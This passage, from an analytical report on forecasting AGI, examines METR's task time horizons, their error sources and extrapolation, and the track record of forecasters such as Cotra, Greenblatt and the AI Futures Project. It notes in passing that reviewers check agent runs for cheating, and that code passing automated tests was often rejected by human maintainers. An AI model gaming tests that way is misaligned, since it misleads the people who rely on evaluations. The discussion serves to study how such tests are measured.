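Outsiders can dispute these descriptions more precisely than a claim that an "era" has arrived. METR could examine whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, and a psychologist could object that a particular test doesn't measure attention. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on its speed-up, and Google DeepMind's framework has no pass mark, so neither gives the public a simple way to check how close AGI is.

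Brockman was answering questions at a product launch, whereas the other two companies were writing policies and research papers, so the contrast between their statements is not fair evidence that OpenAI is careless and its competitors are careful. OpenAI also publishes detailed measurements outside model launches, including the task completion rates behind its "research intern" announcement.

### Commercial incentives

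OpenAI had a lot to gain from the AGI claim. The company was preparing for a potential $850 billion stock flotation at the time, according to Kagi News. Nvidia, whose chief executive agreed with Brockman, is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that AI companies need.

These interests make the statement weaker evidence, though they don't make the claim false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model meets a particular definition of AGI. If the company would announce success 90% of the time when the model meets the definition and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the announcement raises the chance only to about 27%. An independent evaluator's report of success would raise it from 20% to about 67% if the evaluator would report success 80% of the time when the model meets the definition and 10% of the time when it doesn't.

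Critics have interests too. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he saw Astra's use of them as vindication. Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2. As with the companies, it is best to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. For example, ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the score. Statements that go against a company's interests also deserve extra weight. OpenAI's launch page, for instance, includes an index that ranks three of Anthropic's models ahead of Astra.

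## Forecasting AGI from the length of tasks agents complete

Brockman was judging an existing model, but people forecasting when AGI will arrive need a measure they can extrapolate and compare with human work. The ECI is hard to use for this because no point on its scale marks human ability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an agent completes with a stated probability. A forecaster can therefore ask when agents' time horizons will reach a month or a year.

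### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the same S shape as the one in the ECI, and one way to write it is

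P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1. The agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

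The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish much sooner than a person would. An agent with a 50% success rate can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

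### From minutes to a work week

METR's first estimates, in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every 7 months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated these estimates in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Model | First estimate of 50% horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval (1.1) |
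|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

The update lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, so progress looked faster although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, so the estimate depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

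Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the update's main results, which are that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

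Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the tasks become too easy as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded January set as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Measuring how long people take on long tasks is also expensive. Having three experts attempt one 100-hour task would take 300 hours, or $30,000 at $100 an hour. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

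### Errors in the human times

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon were twice METR's estimate, the doubling time would be the same.

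An error that affects only the long tasks could change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional's, and the horizon would be growing faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

A second problem is that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI better at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and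 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend probably overstates how much they improved in that period. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises more regularly with length for longer tasks.

### Extending the trend

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year. With a doubling time of 7 months, it grows by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026, and counting 2,000 hours as a year of work, the two rates give:

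| Doubling time | 50% horizon in November 2027 | 50% horizon reaches a work year | 80% horizon reaches a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 400 hours | July 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | 130 hours | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, so the 80% horizon reaches a given task length two doublings later.

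The forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the target. Requiring three years of work instead of one adds about 6 months at the faster rate, whereas switching to the slower rate adds more than a year and a half. The forecast also depends on the starting point. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and getting from the bottom of that range to the top takes 13 months at the faster rate.

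Such an extrapolation also assumes the trend won't change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed-up to AI companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. Readers noticed that growth in the 80% horizon had already returned to roughly its old rate after o3. But the trend could steepen if AI speeds up AI research.

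### What the tasks show about web research

METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can check the result. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

If an agent's horizon for writing research reports were a tenth of its horizon for software but doubled just as fast, reports would lag software by about a year. If the horizon for reports doubled only every 7 months, the lag would keep growing. A forecast for AGI therefore needs the growth rate in slower fields as well as in software.

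Much web research that takes a person hours also isn't a long task in METR's sense. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and applies the same reasoning to finding a detail in millions of words of text. The search through 500 station museums, which would take a person nearly 17 hours, is therefore closer to 500 two-minute tasks. A high BrowseComp score is weak evidence that an agent could keep a difficult argument consistent over 17 hours of work. Writing a report is closer to that kind of work, because a source found late can change the conclusions drawn from earlier ones.

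Human graders also tend to be stricter than programs. METR's *Notes* describe a check in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Long reports have no automated test as clear as running code, so an agent's horizon for acceptable reports could be much shorter than for software.

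Naam finds an even larger gap in AI companies' own work. His reconstruction of the benchmark trend puts the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times his estimate from Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

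Naam considers the objection, among others, that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the example curve above, this would cut the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of its true length. That fourfold error is large, but it leaves most of a 133-fold gap unexplained.

### How forecasters use the evidence

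In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. Weeks later, a result of 12 hours came out for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her year-end estimate to more than 100 hours. She put little weight on the exact 12-hour figure, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Other agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take people weeks or months.

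To get from such tasks to larger projects, Cotra considers the assumption that people can divide long projects into short ones. Debugging one failing test is hard to share among several people, but a month-long software project usually has parts that different people can build. If all large projects consisted of 80-hour pieces, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size without a year-long horizon, with other agents as managers. Cotra doubts that this will fully work because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. However, agents are cheap and patient, so they can keep much more detailed records than a human team would.

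In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. He had seen fairly strong arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs could bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours. His conclusion assumes that progress in software engineering is a good guide to progress toward AGI, and that a few months of slower progress are informative about the next few years.

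The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used several kinds of evidence, but its founders at first relied heavily on time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that an AI company would keep using even if the alternative were losing all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo now assumed that the horizon doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

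By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) had doubts about this method, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, and assumed that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as normal and the gain doubles every six months, they would work twice as fast as normal in six months, 3 times in a year and 5 times in 18 months.

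The group's latest forecast depends mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

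To get from faster progress to a superhuman researcher, they assume that AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, will keep improving at the recent rate. When they restricted their main model to futures that match METR's estimate, AI in September 2026 typically had the research taste of a median human researcher. This is hard to reconcile with models' weak results on *TASTE* and on METR's judgment tasks. These tests are small, and a model might be better at choosing training experiments than at judging safety proposals. But the tests are direct evidence about an ability that the forecasters had to infer. The wide uncertainty in METR's estimate also carries over to the forecast.

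AI's progress in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His argument depends on AI research being similar enough to mathematics for the same methods to work. The two are partly similar, because a company can measure whether a training method improves a small model. His forecast for every field is more doubtful, since many fields have no comparable measurement.

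Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. The two estimates are consistent if AI either reaches this level during the current expansion in computing power or takes much longer. *METR Time Horizons* explains the reasoning for such a split. Companies can't keep buying chips at the present rate for long after 2030 because it would cost trillions of dollars, so progress that depends on those purchases would slow. The argument is weaker if new training methods can replace much of the extra computing power, as the growth since 2024 suggests.

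### Judgment, learning on the job and slow feedback

These forecasters mostly accept that agents will keep improving at software. They disagree about whether other abilities will hold AI back or improve quickly enough that the delay hardly matters.

Judgment is currently the models' clearest weakness. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that software agents were also weak a few years ago. To test this, METR would have to repeat the judgment tasks with new models over several years and see whether the scores follow a similar curve.

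Time horizons reveal less about learning on the job, because METR compares agents with people who are new to the project. Suppose a newcomer takes 8 hours to fix a fault and an experienced employee takes 2. An agent that does as well as the newcomer has an 8-hour horizon on that task but may still be a poor substitute for the employee. Patel argued in 2025 that language models' lack of continual learning made it hard to get human-like work out of them. His later evidence from mathematics doesn't fully answer this, because a mathematician can find most of the background to a famous problem in published papers, while an employee learns much of it from colleagues. Detailed notes of the kind Cotra describes might fill some of the gap.

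Slow feedback could limit what models learn through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML tasks, where models work without external tools, and suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. This would be consistent with recent gains coming from training on particular kinds of work. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

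However, none of these weaknesses has visibly slowed AI research so far. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. This is a good reason to expect some further acceleration, but it is less informative about what happens once agents do nearly all the checkable work and judgment becomes the main limit.

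### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions:

| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not publicly shown |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A rate of progress on several measures | About 65% of that rate in 2025, later revised to 75% |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | No slowdown by November 2026 |
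| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About a work week by November |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7 times by November | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 times |

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), predicted faster progress than has occurred. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that if progress ran at 65% of the predicted rate, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

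By November, the same group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The earlier result can also be right, because it concerns what models can do, not how much they help researchers. AI may speed up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate of the speed-up may be too high.

Greenblatt's update also looked different by about February 2026, when models reached the 8-hour horizon he had considered possible by August 2025, although the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough that its true horizon might have been shorter. Cotra's revised forecast of more than 100 hours is still unresolved. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would reach 100 hours in late January 2027, slightly too late for the forecast, but companies have released stronger models since GPT-6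 Astra.

Anthropic's forecast comes closest to a test of AGI itself. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's standard, which requires abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". Greenblatt doubted the date. AI has since proved major theorems, but public models fall well short of that standard in most disciplines, and none that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for ordinary employees. The forecast could still come true, because Anthropic has stronger unreleased models and a few months left, but the public evidence makes that unlikely.
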